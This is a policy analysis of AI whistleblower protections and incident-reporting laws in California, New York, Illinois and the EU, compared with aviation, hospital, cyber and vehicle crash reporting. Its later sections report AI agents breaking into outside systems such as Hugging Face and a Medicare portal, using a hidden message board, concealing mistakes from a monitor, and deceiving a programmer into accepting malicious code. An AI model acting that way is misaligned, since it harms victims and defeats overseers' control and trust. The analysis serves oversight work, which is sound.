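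*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends that an AI whistleblower program offer rewards, protection, anonymous reporting and advice to people who are still deciding, and that it have enough staff and money to handle the reports. The recommendations are sensible, but case studies of people who came forward can't show what would have persuaded others to do so.

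No published figure shows what share of SEC tips are sound. The number of awards is a poor guide, because a correct tip earns nothing if the penalties are under $1 million or the agency never brings a case. Companies' internal hotlines are a rough comparison. NAVEX, a firm that runs many of them, reported that its typical client confirmed about 45% of the reports it investigated in 2023. But the companies were judging complaints about themselves, and many of those complaints concerned personnel matters rather than fraud.

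### Two people and 14,000 tips

In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them, or at least 56%. The same two people sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips in 2023 and about 12,000 of roughly 27,000 in 2025. Excluding their tips, the total was fairly steady from 2022 to 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways SEC Whistleblower Annual Report* (2024). It then rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000 in 2025. The SEC has not named the two people or disclosed whether any of their tips were useful.

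The SEC's power to bar serial filers doesn't solve this problem, because it covers applications for awards and so doesn't affect a person who sends thousands of tips but never applies for one. Someone who files three or more frivolous applications can lose the right to any award. The SEC (2021) used this power against two people who had each filed hundreds of applications unrelated to the cases they cited and had ignored repeated warnings. It barred one more person in fiscal 2024 and five in fiscal 2025.

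Even so, weak tips do much less damage than weak subpoenas, because a tip doesn't require a company to produce a document or a provider to name a customer. The pair's tips in 2024 outnumbered the RIAA's known subpoenas in 2003 by more than eight to one, but lawyers, accountants and market specialists in a separate SEC office read the tips first. If they find nothing in a tip, the accused company may never hear of it. A bad tip takes up the agency's time, whereas a bad subpoena immediately costs the respondent money or exposes the identity of an affected third party.

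This advantage depends on the agency. Many poor tips can delay finding a good one, and an understaffed office may miss it. A tip that passes the screening can also lead to an administrative subpoena, which courts enforce under a lenient standard. Officials who already want to punish a company might use a weak tip as an excuse. A tip can also reveal secrets itself. An employee who attaches an incident log may give the government a user's conversation, and the user will get no notice.

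The False Claims Act provides less screening. The Justice Department has historically taken over no more than about a quarter of relators' suits, and a relator may usually continue alone after the department declines. If a judge finds the allegations specific enough, the relator can then demand the defendant's documents like any other plaintiff. A relator suing over false safety claims could therefore obtain a developer's files even after the government had reviewed the case and declined to take it over.

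### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees are unlikely to use any of these channels if they believe a contract forbids it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, declined to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

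Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from their promises, and let Kokotajlo keep his equity. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included similar promises and said it would not enforce them.

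OpenAI may never have carried out its threat to take away equity, but the threat could still deter former employees from speaking because they could not know that it wouldn't. The secrecy clause also kept them from sharing their experiences in public. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, identifies the fear of losing equity as a reason employees don't warn the government. It recommends that developers promise not to enforce any ban on criticism about risks.

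That wording came from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published in June 2024. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

In July anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get permission before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any right to an award. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. SEC rules forbid impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, and the agency brought a record 11 cases over such conduct in fiscal 2024. Seven companies paid more than $3 million in total over agreements that, among other things,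 made employees waive awards. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over settlements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves.

The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. But an AI developer's employee can use the SEC program only if her concern involves securities law. She could report that her company had misled investors about a dangerous model, but not simply that the model was dangerous.

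### What California's law protects

SB 53, California's incident-reporting law, partly fills this gap. Since January 1, 2026, a developer of the most powerful models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Nor may it use a contract to prevent the report. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. She may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

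The definitions, as published on FindLaw, narrow this protection considerably. They cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with weapons work that otherwise requires experts, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that this excludes an enormous cyberattack if a human directed the model to carry it out.

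It's hard to tell in advance who is covered. LawAI thinks the phrase could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident might not learn whether she is covered until after the company has fired her and a court has heard the case.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law don't cover contractors, outside evaluators or employees' relatives, though developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts would have protected contractors and board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry.

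"Illusion" is too strong, however, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 created new legal duties, so that protection now covers reports that a developer has hidden a critical safety incident or made misleading claims about its safeguards. The narrow definition matters when an employee sees a serious danger but no violation. The burden of warning the government then falls on a poorly defined group of staff, as Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues.

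The list of recipients in California's AI law doesn't include the public or the press, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who warn the public. A covered employee who gave the same information to a newspaper instead of a listed recipient would have to rely on other protections.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel. LawAI points out that this standard is lower than the one for protection against retaliation, so an employee could properly report an honest hunch and have no protection under SB 53 if the company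 identified and fired her.

Employees who do sue get a burden of proof much like the one in Murray's case. Judges considering a temporary order must also consider the chilling effect of retaliation on other employees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so private suits will have to provide most of the deterrent. Tech Policy Press objects that the new provisions don't include compensatory or punitive damages. LawAI believes whistleblowers could still recover damages, but courts will probably have to decide.

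A valid report may also produce no action. California protects AI employees who report a danger, but LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the danger breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. The SEC, by contrast, can screen a tip, investigate it and impose a penalty.

### Retaliation suits from AI employees

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in California state court in June 2026. Kim, who now heads an AI safety think tank, says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He alleges that he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in the company's chatbot, Grok, as Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports. He also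 claims that the company's leaders targeted him for trying to place guardrails on Grok, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

These are one side's allegations. They also show that SB 53's new protection covers few of the concerns an AI employee is likely to have. A biased chatbot, for example, is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An employee worried about bias would do better to rely on the general law, by showing that she reasonably believed the bias broke a law against discrimination.

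In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company, saying it had fired him days after he documented warnings that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The risk of a robot killing one person falls far below SB 53's threshold of 50 people, though ordinary workplace safety law may cover it.

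### The federal bill and the European channel

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect contractors, current employees and former employees who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

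They could tell a federal regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior at work. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could later go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill offers no reward. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it would protect someone who, like Somers, had spoken only to a manager. Like the TRAIN Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

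Employees in the European Union can already contact a specialized regulator, the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure mailbox. The office can also demand documents from a model's developer, so it has a way to check the reports.

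The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to start protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act on August 2, 2026. The directive also covers contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco can send a tip to the EU's AI Office, but if she is fired for it, she may struggle to use European law to get her job back.

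### Security secrets and silence

AI developers have good reasons to require employees to keep information confidential, since a careless public warning could expose security details, dangerous test results or users' conversations.

A ban on criticism protects none of this, because a former employee can say that a company is careless without revealing how to break into its systems. Developers could therefore keep confidentiality duties and drop non-disparagement terms, as OpenAI largely did, with little loss of security.

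Disputes about genuine secrets are harder. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for telling the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. The two sides may have sincerely disagreed about what was sensitive, and a rule that lets either the employee or the employer decide alone is open to abuse.

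Since 2016, federal trade secret law has offered a compromise by protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The recipient can examine the evidence without revealing it to rivals or attackers. But the protection doesn't mention dangers that are legal, the same gap criticized in the open letter. Legislators could extend it to the dangers covered by SB 53 or Grassley's bill.

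Employees also need to know what they may say. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may withhold information even from reviewers their company has hired, for fear of breaching a contract. It suggests that managers explain exactly what employees may share and let reviewers hold private interviews. Naming the permitted recipients in the contract would also help, because few employees will risk their savings on a lawyer's interpretation of a vague exception.

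Even an encrypted website may be too risky for reporting the most dangerous details. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that employees report in person at a building guarded by the body that checks compliance. But an employer watching the building could identify a lone visitor, and sending every employee there to hide who is reporting would be impractical at a large company.

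## Mandatory incident reports and their confidentiality

Incident-reporting laws require companies to report certain events without being asked, so disclosure doesn't depend on an employee risking her job or an outsider guessing that a record exists. Some systems instead make reporting voluntary and offer protection in return. Either way, lawmakers must decide who can read the reports, whether officials may use them against the sender, and how much the public learns.

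Four federal systems outside AI settled these questions very differently.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA (2022) | Crash-reporting order for automated vehicles (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is reporting mandatory? | No | No | Yes, once a final rule takes effect | Yes |
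| What is reported? | Unsafe events and near misses | Medical errors, near misses and the analysis of them | Substantial cyberattacks and ransom payments | Certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance |
| Who receives it? | NASA | Private patient safety organizations | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | The road-safety regulator, NHTSA |
| What protects the reporter? | Anonymity, and usually no penalty for an unintended violation | A privilege against disclosure in court | Limits on using the report in lawsuits and regulatory enforcement | Confidentiality for business secrets only |
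| What does the public see? | Searchable reports without names | Combined data without names | Anonymized quarterly summaries | Individual reports, some with redactions |

### Pilots report to an agency that can't punish them

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

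The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if it was unintentional, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

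NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Confidentiality probably explains part of that growth, but electronic filing and airlines' own reporting programs, which send NASA copies, also contributed. The reports can't show how common a danger is, because nobody knows how many pilots encountered it and didn't report it.

NASA tried to fill that gap by surveying about 24,000 pilots, but it refused to release the results when the Associated Press requested them, partly on the grounds that they might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. NASA's administrator rejected that reason before Congress in October 2007, and the agency released redacted data on December 31. Unlike keeping pilots' names confidential, protecting the airlines' reputation had not made people more willing to speak.

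### Hospitals, and what a privilege should cover

Hospitals worry more about malpractice lawyers than about regulators. Under the 2005 Act, a hospital can send an account of an error to a patient safety organization, a private body on a federal list, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. The account and the analysis become "patient safety work product", which courts generally can't order anyone to disclose. Someone who leaks it may have to pay a penalty. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other records the hospital keeps separately.

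In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But legal privilege doesn't ensure that staff report harm. The same inspector general found in 2012 that staff had entered only about 14% of the harm to hospitalized Medicare patients in their hospitals' own reporting systems. A 2025 report found that hospitals still failed to capture half of it. Staff often didn't regard what had happened as reportable harm.

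Courts have narrowed the privilege where hospitals used it to withhold reports that they had to make anyway. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at a Florida hospital, her family requested its adverse incident records. State law required the hospital to keep some of these, and Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see them. The hospital argued that the records were privileged because it had put them in its patient safety system, but Florida's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Kentucky's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), and in 2016 the federal government issued guidance taking the same view of records required by other laws.

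The narrowing has limits, because a federal appeals court held in 2024, in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, that a document can keep the privilege even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose. The Florida court's distinction is more useful to lawmakers. It separates a candid analysis that a hospital might never write without protection from a basic report that the law already requires. The state may have to offer confidentiality to get the analysis, but it can get the report without doing so.

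### Cyberattacks: broad protection and a late start

CIRCIA requires companies in critical industries to report a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and plaintiffs can't use them as evidence. Regulators generally can't punish a company using information they obtained only from its report.

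A company that fails to report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information, then issue an administrative subpoena, and finally have the Justice Department go to court. CISA may share the company's response to a subpoena with prosecutors and regulators. These rules give companies a reason to report promptly without giving immunity to those that hide an attack.

Nobody can yet measure whether the bargain works, because the duty to report depends on a rule that CISA has struggled to finish. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations and produce about 210,000 reports through 2033. Industry groups objected that this was far too broad. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved the target to May 2026. Four years after Congress passed the law, companies still did not know exactly what they would have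 to report.

### Crash reports with the story removed

NHTSA moved faster because it didn't need a new statute. In June 2021 it ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was active in the 30 seconds before the crash. It originally required a first report of the most serious crashes within a day, and extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

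The first public figures, released in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. This didn't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla had many cars using the system and received crash data from them automatically, while some competitors learned of a crash only if a customer complained. A company that monitors its products well may therefore look worse than one that doesn't. AI developers would face the same problem if the public compared their incident counts.

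NHTSA publishes the individual reports but lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. For years Tesla withheld the narratives, while its competitor Waymo generally let NHTSA publish them. *The Washington Post* sued for the missing details, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to compare versions of its software. That argument is plausible for a version number but weaker for a description of how a car hit a pedestrian, especially when a competitor discloses the same thing.

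The regulator could still use the information that was redacted for the public. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Outsiders could see that crashes had happened but couldn't easily have found the pattern of poor visibility.

An incomplete report is a more serious problem, because it misleads the regulator too. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA could catch the omission because the crash took place on a public street, with a victim, witnesses and other agencies involved.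 Many AI incidents happen entirely on a developer's own computers, where a regulator would be less likely to discover an omission.

### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report critical safety incidents. The three laws define the term almost identically and apply it to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

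1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

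The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models |
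|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the duty start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What must developers report? | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| How soon? | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
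| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Can outsiders request it? | No, it is exempt | No, it is exempt | No, it is exempt | The Act's confidentiality rules apply |
| Is there a public summary? | Anonymized, every year from 2027 | Anonymized, every year from 2028 | Anonymized, every year from 2029 | The reporting article requires none |
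| What is the maximum penalty for not reporting? | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it might not cover a model that is about to hurt someone for the first time.

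New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws in California and Illinois do the same. Under all three, a start-up that trained a frontier model would face no stated fine for failing to report.

### How much deception is enough?

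The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require someone to have been harmed, so it is the closest equivalent in these laws to the near misses that NASA collects. How courts and officials interpret it will largely determine how many reports the states receive.

A developer has to report a model's deception only if it meets several conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against the developer, not a user or a stranger, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. It must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, with the same threshold as in California's whistleblower rules (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).

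Real cases can fail different conditions. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a British government test in which an AI agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The case fails the second condition because the agent deceived the programmer, not its developer. In another case, copies of an OpenAI model in training wrote themselves notes to conceal their mistakes, and a monitor caught the notes six weeks later. This deception was aimed at the developer and occurred outside any test for deception. But OpenAI could say that hiding mistakes is different from subverting controls, and that a few invented figures don't make a catastrophe more likely. A regulator might reply that the law is meant to catch powerful models with a habit of concealment. The law's text supports either reading, and the developer is the first to decide which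 one applies.

The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception. Developers who were testing a model's hacking skills when it broke into a real company, as happened in the summer of 2026, couldn't rely on that exception just because they were running a test. They would more likely argue that the model hadn't deceived them, or that nothing close to a catastrophe had followed.

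Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and found that nearly every one "appears to fall outside" the California definition. They are criminologists, and they leave it to a separate analysis to determine whether each incident meets the legal thresholds. Their sample also excludes incidents that never became public. Still, the result follows fairly directly from the definition's text, because most of these incidents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

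Under the first category, even a foreign intelligence service's theft of a frontier model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident if nobody had yet been hurt. California's legislators evidently considered a wider version, because the definition in the law's whistleblower chapter, unlike the one in its reporting chapter, also counts thefts that result in loss of property.

New York originally required reports on a wider range of events than California. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced this definition with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. New York will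 therefore receive reports of critical incidents sooner than California, but it will miss many of the earlier warnings that the first version would have covered.

The narrow definition is defensible because a vague duty could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, and the objections to CIRCIA show how hard it is to define an incident for 316,000 organizations. But only a few companies train frontier models, so even a much broader duty would produce far fewer reports than NASA handles. Ezell and colleagues use the international distinction between an incident, which has caused harm, and a hazard, which could plausibly cause it. A law could require quick reports of incidents and short periodic lists of hazards. This would keep most of the benefit of a broader duty without requiring an urgent filing for every odd result.

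California also made the definition hard to revise. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to include ways to adapt its thresholds as the technology changes. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office, by contrast, may propose changes to any part of the law in its annual report. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements by rule, including information about what happened after an incident.

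### What the report says, and who may use it

A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may correct the report later but doesn't have to. The report doesn't have to include logs, the model's written reasoning or an explanation of the cause. Ezell and colleagues criticize voluntary incident databases for lacking this kind of material, and the state laws don't guarantee it either. Developers must also send quarterly summaries about internal use, but Charnock and colleagues observe that SB 53 doesn't specify what they have to disclose about it.

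Developers report much more under the ninth commitment of the European code of practice, including the chain of events, the model's role, the harm and the root cause. They update the report every four weeks until the problem is resolved and file a final version within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. The five-day category explicitly includes the theft of model weights, which the American definition covers only if someone gets hurt.

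The code is optional, but a developer that rejects it must show some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission (2025) published more detailed draft guidance on a different duty, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. The draft does not cover reports about general-purpose models.

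New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts both incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public-records law, and the exemption still applies when the office sends a copy to another agency. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that releasing a report might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an unpatched weakness, but it doesn't explain why the exemption has no end date and covers the whole report, including facts that wouldn't help an attacker. The federal Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, normally requires officials to release the parts of a record that they can separate from the exempt material.

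The annual summaries may not make up for this. They must be anonymous and combined, which works well for 100,000 pilots. But there are only a few frontier developers, so almost any useful detail would identify the company, and a cautious office might publish little more than a count of reports. If the narrow definition produces no reports, readers could mistake a count of zero for evidence that nothing went wrong.

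The developer, though, gets little protection. None of the three state laws prevents the attorney general from using an incident report in a case against the company that filed it, or stops an injured person from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. Officials in all three states may pass the reports to other parts of government. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says a report under the Act isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

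The states keep incident reports secret from the public but give little protection to whoever files them, while the aviation system does nearly the opposite. A developer that is unsure whether an event must be reported faces a possible $1 million fine for not reporting it and a possible investigation if it does. CIRCIA offers a better model because it limits how regulators can use a prompt report, but not how they can use information subpoenaed from a company that failed to report. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could escape the consequences of its own recklessness by reporting it. The FAA refuses to protect deliberate violations for this reason.

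### Who checks that developers report?

A duty to report is weak if developers who ignore it are unlikely to be caught. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair because, although California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, their offices "may" read those reports but don't have to, and an outsider would seldom have the evidence.

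Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

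The attorney general can request access to the audit report, but the state too gets only a redacted version, and the developer makes the redactions itself. The law lets the developer remove trade secrets, security details and anything whose disclosure would threaten public safety, and normally requires it to describe what it removed and why. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a violation would need some other legal power, such as a subpoena, to read the removed text. NHTSA, by contrast, reads the parts of a crash report that it withholds from the public.

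The audit may also miss incidents that a developer should have reported but didn't. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's published safety framework, its transparency reports and the truth of its statements about risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. An auditor can still examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and the developer must follow it. But no provision clearly requires the auditor to search the incident logs for unreported incidents.

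All three states would also let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, if their officials designate one. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. California's text expressly allows officials to designate a federal law that doesn't require reports to the state, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports altogether. Illinois would accept a federal law only if that law also required independent audits.

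## How outsiders learned of the AI incidents of 2026

California's incident-reporting law was in force throughout 2026, but the public learned of that year's AI incidents in other ways. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute entered outside computer systems or used websites in ways nobody had authorized. Victims, developers and people searching the open web revealed these events, some within days and one after more than six months. The delays below run from the first known date of each event.

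| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Who told them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 (the break-in); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | The victim, then OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI agents use a hidden message board during training | From May 12 | August 5 | OpenAI | 85 days |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | From May 24 | September 4 | Independent researchers | 103 days |
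| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | September 10 (the government); September 24 (the public) | OpenAI, then the prime minister | 83 days; 97 days |
| Agents route web traffic through a scanning service | From March 6 | September 23 | Independent researchers | 201 days |
| OpenAI's series of 19 cases | Mostly May and June | In batches, up to October 16 | OpenAI | Up to 168 days for a case from May |
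| Claude models enter outside systems during tests | Several dates | July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic | Differs by incident |
| Agents misbehave in British government tests | July 25–28 | By August 26 | The government testers | At most 32 days |

Like the sample that Lemieux and Abouzeid coded, the table leaves out incidents that never became public, so these figures probably understate the usual delay.

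### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the break-in on July 20, told Hugging Face, and publicly disclosed their role on July 21.

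OpenAI acted quickly after the alert, but it had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was.

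Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, but OpenAI had the records that identified the intruder. Hugging Face might still be looking for an unknown attacker without OpenAI's admission. OpenAI would have found agents misbehaving on its own network even if Hugging Face had announced nothing, but it might have taken longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

Other details came out gradually. In late July, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Hugging Face had mentioned an unnamed "third-party provider", which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified on July 29 as the cloud company Modal. Modal replied that nobody had compromised its platform and that a customer had left part of its own system open to anyone on the internet.

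OpenAI first described the hidden message board at a security conference on August 5 and published a 37-page report on August 26. Forlini points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and includes no code. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, was shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The Decoder reported that in late July the independent evaluator METR urged AI companies to systematically log agent misbehavior and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigations. OpenAI agreed to an investigation on July 29. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

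| | What METR got | What OpenAI kept back or excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises for two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group | The original plan allowed only two days |
| Questions | Seven, covering the agents' actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment | Whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI investigated |
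| Period | June 26 to July 13 | Earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and any use of the main model involved |
| Money | About $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models | METR took no fee |
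| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | The right to remove any non-public information, and a limit of 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

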